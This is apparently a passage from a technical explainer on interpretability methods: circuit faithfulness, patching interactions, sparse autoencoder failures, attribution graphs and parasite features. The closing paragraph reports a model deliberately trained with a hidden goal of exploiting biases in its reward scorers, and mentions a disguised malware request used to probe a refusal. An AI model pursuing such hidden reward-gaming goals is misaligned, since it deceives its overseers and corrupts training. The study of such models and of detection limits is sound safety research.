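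The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues' score agreed in direction with an independent measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests on four types of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a list of primary heads to remove, so it cannot find redundancy around a mechanism that nobody has noticed.

### What a faithfulness score measures

Most papers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well it performs when researchers remove everything outside it. Wang and colleagues' circuit retained 87% of the model's logit difference. A common version today, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), also corrects for what remains when one removes everything:

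faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything removed) / (whole model's score − score with everything removed)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. A companion measure, completeness, scores the model without the circuit instead of the circuit, and its ideal value is 0. This is a much weaker test than Wang and colleagues' because it removes only the whole circuit, never part of it. Given the figures above for 26, 118 and 144 heads, the IOI circuit would have a faithfulness of about 0.61 and a completeness of about −0.29.

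Much of the gap between 87% and 0.61 comes from the method of removal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) scored the same circuit in several reasonable ways. Replacing activity with activity from a single corrupted prompt gave lower scores than replacing it with an average. Removing heads at every token gave lower scores than removing them only at the tokens where the circuit didn't include them. Cutting individual connections between components, the method that best fits the original hypothesis, gave a median well above 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the method of removal partly defines the task a circuit has to perform.

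An incomplete circuit can also score well. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46, because the effects of omitting helpful and harmful heads balanced out. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem, since a circuit with only half of the helpful components can seem to recover all of a model's performance.

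### When the interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a limit on the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the clean and corrupted prompts, and δ_B the change in the rest of the stream that it writes to. Then

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (maximum curvature)

where curvature describes how far the later layers depart from a straight-line response between the two prompts. The interaction is therefore small when the prompts are similar or the later layers respond almost linearly. It is exactly zero when the effects of the component and the rest simply add.

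Their rankings of heads follow this pattern. The table shows the rank correlation between NIE and PIE across all heads, where 1 means that noising and denoising put them in the same order:

| Task | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, singular swapped for plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| IOI, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
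| IOI, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

However, using very similar prompts makes the interaction small partly because the experiment no longer tests the part of the mechanism that detects repeated names. When the two names are swapped, the corrupted sentence still repeats a name, so the heads that detect repetition have little change to respond to. Four of these heads then fall outside the top 26 under noising, including L5H5, which ranks second when the prompts use three new names.

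Interactions are also rare in the models that researchers often use to test circuit-finding methods. Tracr is a tool that compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a small transformer, so the correct circuit is known. It stores each of the program's variables in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Across 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of them. Miller and colleagues showed that three automated methods recovered the circuits of two Tracr models perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of removal as the methods. This is a useful check that the software works, but it is weak evidence about how the methods perform on trained models, where components often interact.

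### Interaction as a diagnostic

Since no choice of direction removes the problem, Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting INT as a result in its own right. In the IOI circuit, its sign and size help show what a head does. A large PIE with a negative INT suggests that other heads can compensate for the head's loss. A PIE near zero with a large positive INT suggests a head that works only in combination with others. A negative PIE with a positive INT marks a head that hurts performance but does less harm when the rest of the model is working normally.

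Calculating INT for 144 heads takes only 290 runs per pair of prompts, because all heads share the fully clean and fully corrupted runs. Testing every pair of heads for cross-interaction would take more than 10,000 runs. Publishing both NIE and PIE would also let readers see whether a ranking depends on the direction of patching.

A component with an INT near zero can still interact with other components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write that INT identifies cases where conclusions hold without a combinatorial search, but their own tables contain a counterexample. The backup head L11H2 has an INT of +0.002, and its NIE and PIE are both −0.36, so it appears to do the same harm regardless of the other heads. But when the three name movers are removed, its effect becomes +0.24. INT does not capture this change because it compares only two states of the rest of the model, entirely clean and entirely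 corrupted, and removing the name movers creates a third.

Finding such cases requires knowing which heads to remove together. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads into groups with distinct roles. Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that heads may not divide so neatly in other models and tasks, in which case the interaction values would mix several relationships and be hard to interpret.

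## Neural networks: explaining behaviour with learned features

Attention heads and MLPs are hard to use in explanations because each takes part in many unrelated behaviours. Single neurons are little better, because a model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the first one's activity as a sum of simpler parts, each meant to stand for one concept. They call these parts features, meaning learned units inside the model rather than input variables such as age.

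### Activity as a sum plus an error

The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes the list of numbers x that a language model holds at some layer and computes a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero. *SAGE* (2025) gives the standard equations:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_pre) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the constants b. Column i of W_d is the direction dᵢ of feature i, the pattern that the feature adds to the activity. Written out, the original activity is

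x = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + ε

where ε is the error, whatever the features fail to reproduce. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

and the second term keeps most features inactive. Researchers then label a feature by reading texts on which it is active.

The sum is exact for any set of features, even useless ones, because the error term ε is defined as whatever the features leave out. An explanation based on the sum can therefore still fail if ε contains something important, a label misdescribes its feature, or a feature's effect on the output depends on which other features are active.

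### What remains in the error

Papers usually report how much of the activity's variance an SAE explains. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how misleading that figure can be. Language models produce a few extremely large values that draw attention to certain tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, which hides its performance on everything else. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, then

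unexplained share outside the direction ≈ overall unexplained share / (1 − w)

For the model Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

A good reconstruction can also use the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on synthetic data made from 3,200 known features. Three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%, but this fell to 43% in a more realistic test where some features were much more common than others.

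### Unstable features and wrong labels

A feature's label is only useful if the feature belongs to the model rather than to one training run of the SAE. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from different random starting points and checked whether each feature had a close match in another run. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

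The same dominant direction causes this. Suppose the activity is (10, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 10 reproduces it. So do two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with activation 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel. Different runs produce different combinations like these. Removing the first of the two features leaves (5, −3.75), and the −3.75 was not in the original activity. It can badly disrupt the later layers, so the feature looks important. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

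A penalty on total activation favours the single feature, since 10 is less than 6.25 + 6.25. In GPT-2, such a penalty raised the share of top features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%. Training the SAE without the main direction and adding it back afterwards also worked well in the affected models, but did not stabilise the other features, since only 44% to 68% of all features recurred in another run.

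Even a stable feature can have the wrong label. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, checked their labels on two-digit addition by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 problems. They found numerous mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, they had taken a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". They expect worse errors on less clear-cut subjects, such as a model's refusals.

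Feature labels can also be too broad. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. A feature that seems to be for outputting "during" therefore covers only some of the contexts in which the model outputs it.

### Effects that depend on combinations

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how well the effects of SAE features add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed random subsets of them, and recorded a behaviour such as the model's preference for the correct verb. They then fitted a sum of separate effects and calculated

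SAR₁ = variance missed by the best sum of single-feature effects / total variance

For the bleeding table, with the two drugs as the features, this would be 4/32.25, or about 12%.

The typical value was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, but it was often small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was 2.2%, and it rose to 12% when the researchers replaced the features with random combinations of them that had the same total. Learned features are therefore closer to additive than arbitrary directions are.

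The result was much worse for steering, in which researchers add features to the activity to change a model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering features while the model Llama-3.1 8B answered exam questions. The table shows how well each fitted model ranked new combinations by their effect, where 1 is perfect:

| Experiment | Separate effects only | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
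| Removing active features (average of 18 settings) | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Steering on exam questions | 0.587 | 0.779 |

In the steering experiment, separate effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding pairs still left 39%.

The good results for removal come from fitting each prompt separately, so a small residual does not show that a feature has the same effect on other prompts. Analysts also cannot judge additivity from the reconstruction error. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs and found that this error was nearly unrelated to mistakes in predicting combined effects.

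*PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for combinations of features to the decoder, the part of the SAE that rebuilds the network's activity. These terms can describe activity that a plain sum of features misses, but later layers can still respond to the features jointly.

### Attribution graphs

To explain a behaviour, researchers also need to know how features affect one another across layers. This is difficult with SAEs because an MLP lies between one layer's features and the next. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a single SAE feature usually combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The paper instead uses transcoders, which take an MLP's input and approximate its output with a sum of sparse features. A transcoder therefore replaces the MLP's computation as well as describing its activity.

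Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, extended this to features that can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers:

yˡ = Σₖ Wᵏˡaᵏ + eˡ

Here yˡ is the MLP output in layer l, aᵏ holds the features that read from layer k, with k no greater than l, and eˡ is the error. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy cases. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024.

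To explain a single prompt, the researchers add the missing error back as a constant. They also fix two quantities at their values on that prompt: the attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each token, and the divisors used in layer normalisation. The total input to a feature t is then a plain sum:

h_t = Σₛ aₛ · w_{s→t}

where s runs over the earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms, aₛ is the activity of s, and w_{s→t} is the strength of its connection to t. Each product becomes an arrow in an attribution graph, which traces the output back to the prompt. The researchers prune the graph, typically removing nine in ten nodes at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained, and group similar features by hand.

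Adding the errors back makes the outputs match the original model exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, as they do for the SAE's sum, so the match is not evidence for the explanation.

### Why the graph holds for one prompt

An attention head multiplies the content of a token's stream by the token's attention weight, and both depend on the input. A product is an interaction, but it becomes linear once one of its factors is fixed. Suppose a head gives a token an attention weight of 0.9, and the token's content would contribute 5 at a weight of 1. The graph shows a contribution of 4.5. If changing another word lowers the weight to 0.1, the same content contributes only 0.5. The graph can't be used to predict this drop, because it treats the weight of 0.9 as a constant.

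The graph sometimes omits the part of the computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues give a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the tokens around option B but does not explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

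The graphs also show only active features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. When the model invents a fact about a familiar name, it does so partly because these features are inactive, so an ordinary graph omits that part of the explanation.

### How often the graphs work

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They report that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their case studies are selected successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

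One reason for failure is error terms, which appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, so tracing stops there. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and the rest from error nodes. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an oddly spelled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what triggered the refusal.

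The researchers tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. In a broader test, they made the same change in the original model and in its error-corrected replacement. The effects were similar in direction one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

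These tests keep the attention patterns fixed, so they cannot reveal the main omission. Ameisen and colleagues add that direct effects between features are "nearly forced" to agree with the graph, because the experiment uses the same fixed connections. The informative predictions are the indirect ones, such as that suppressing feature A weakens B, which weakens C and changes the output.

### Simplified models on new inputs

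Ameisen and colleagues also warn that a replacement model with no error on its training data could still compute a different function from the original model and fail on unfamiliar inputs. The two parabolas that imitate x₁x₂ when the features are correlated are a small example.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified the internal activity of small transformers and compared the results with the originals. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar kinds of data but less well on new kinds.

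Later work therefore tests graphs against the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends attribution graphs to FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator, and checks the predicted effects by removing features in the generator itself. It reports accuracy comparable to an earlier result for a language model, although the 86 features whose causes it traced came from its own case studies rather than an independent sample. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping of features, which reduces manual work but does not recover what the graph omits.

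### Parasite features

Some researchers make the stronger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test it, they look for an internal variable that corresponds to a step in the algorithm, patch in its value from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They don't know in advance where the variable is, so they use distributed alignment search, which learns a change of coordinates that makes the patched outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

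*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the search can succeed by connecting two directions that the network does not connect. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and pushing the activity along the other changes the output.

Take the carried 1 in 27 + 64 = 91. If the network has a variable for the carry, copying its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change 91 to 81. Suppose the activity has a direction c that is 1 when there is a carry and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. Suppose also that raising the activity along a direction t by 10 raises the answer by 10, and that t is normally 0. The search can choose the coordinates

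z = c and w = t − 10c

For 27 + 64, z is 1 and w is −10. Copying z from 18 + 11 sets c to 0 and leaves w at −10, so t = w + 10c = −10 and the answer becomes 81. Every such swap gives the predicted result, although the network never uses c and the link between c and t exists only in the learned coordinates.

Sutter and colleagues prove that coordinates of this kind exist whenever a network has both a separating direction and a steering direction, and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart. They then found such features in two trained models.

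The first case study used an invented rule that no competent speaker follows, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". The model was Pythia-1b, a small language model that handles real subject-verb agreement well. The search still found a feature that appeared to let the subject's gender control the verb.

The second case study was the carry in Llama-3.1-8B's addition, which other researchers had proposed as a plausible real variable. Searches limited to rotating the coordinates did not find it, but a slightly more flexible search seemed to. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two coordinates found by that search, the model still solved 98.8% of addition problems, versus 99.1% when intact. This result alone is not conclusive, because other components can compensate for a removal, as the backup name movers do. But Sutter and colleagues could also use the direction that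 separates carries to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

An explanation has to pass the swap test, because if the network uses a variable in the proposed way, changing that variable must change the output accordingly. Passing is not sufficient, because the search may have found a route to the output that the network does not normally use. Sutter and colleagues suggest plotting the outputs over the learned coordinates. The separating and steering directions can line up for real subject–verb agreement, but they were at right angles in both parasitic cases. Their results do not rule out a carry variable in Llama, perhaps in a nonlinear form. They only speculate that SAEs could merge unrelated directions into one feature.

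### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even without a parasitic link, a swap test may support more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025), cited by Sutter and colleagues, shows that researchers can match one network to several different algorithms.

A tiny network for XOR illustrates the problem. With inputs of 0 or 1, it computes

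h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

One explanation is that the network counts the inputs that are on (h₁) and subtracts 2 if both are. Another is that it computes OR (h₁ − h₂) and subtracts AND (h₂). We can test them by running the network with both inputs off and copying in either the count or OR from the case where both are on, while keeping h₂ at 0. Copying the count gives an output of 2, as the first explanation predicts, and copying OR gives 1, as the second predicts. Both explanations also predict the results of every other swap correctly, because they express the same two numbers in different coordinates.

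The two explanations still differ on whether the network counts its inputs or only checks that at least one is on. As with the different readings of a GA2M, choosing between them requires a further convention, such as preferring the network's own units as variables.

### Predictions that came true

The best evidence for learned features comes from interventions whose results the researchers predicted. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph includes a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and added California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

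This result is harder to dismiss than a successful alignment search, because the search learns coordinates that make swaps work, whereas nobody trained the Texas and California features to change the answer. The researchers also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. However, they chose how strongly to intervene, and replacing Texas with places outside the US sometimes required a stronger intervention.

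The method also showed, to the researchers' surprise, that features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active after a line of verse ending in "grab it", before the model began the next line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a later study in which Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call this planning only if the model represents the word before writing it and that representation influences the word.

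Some predictions from the graph are only roughly right. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, so the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

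Other researchers can now repeat such experiments because Anthropic has released its circuit-tracing tools as open source. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have published replications and extensions on the website Neuronpedia.

For some uses, a partial explanation of a model's behaviour is enough. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It finds that attribution graphs are more fragmented for wrong answers than for correct ones, and proposes training a classifier to flag likely errors from the graph's shape. The classifier could work with incomplete graphs as long as their shape helped predict errors.

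An incomplete method can also find faults. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Features representing those biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even on unrelated subjects. This finding was useful although much of the model remained unexplained. But Lindsey and colleagues say that their method would be very likely to miss important safety-relevant computation, so a search that finds no problem should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.
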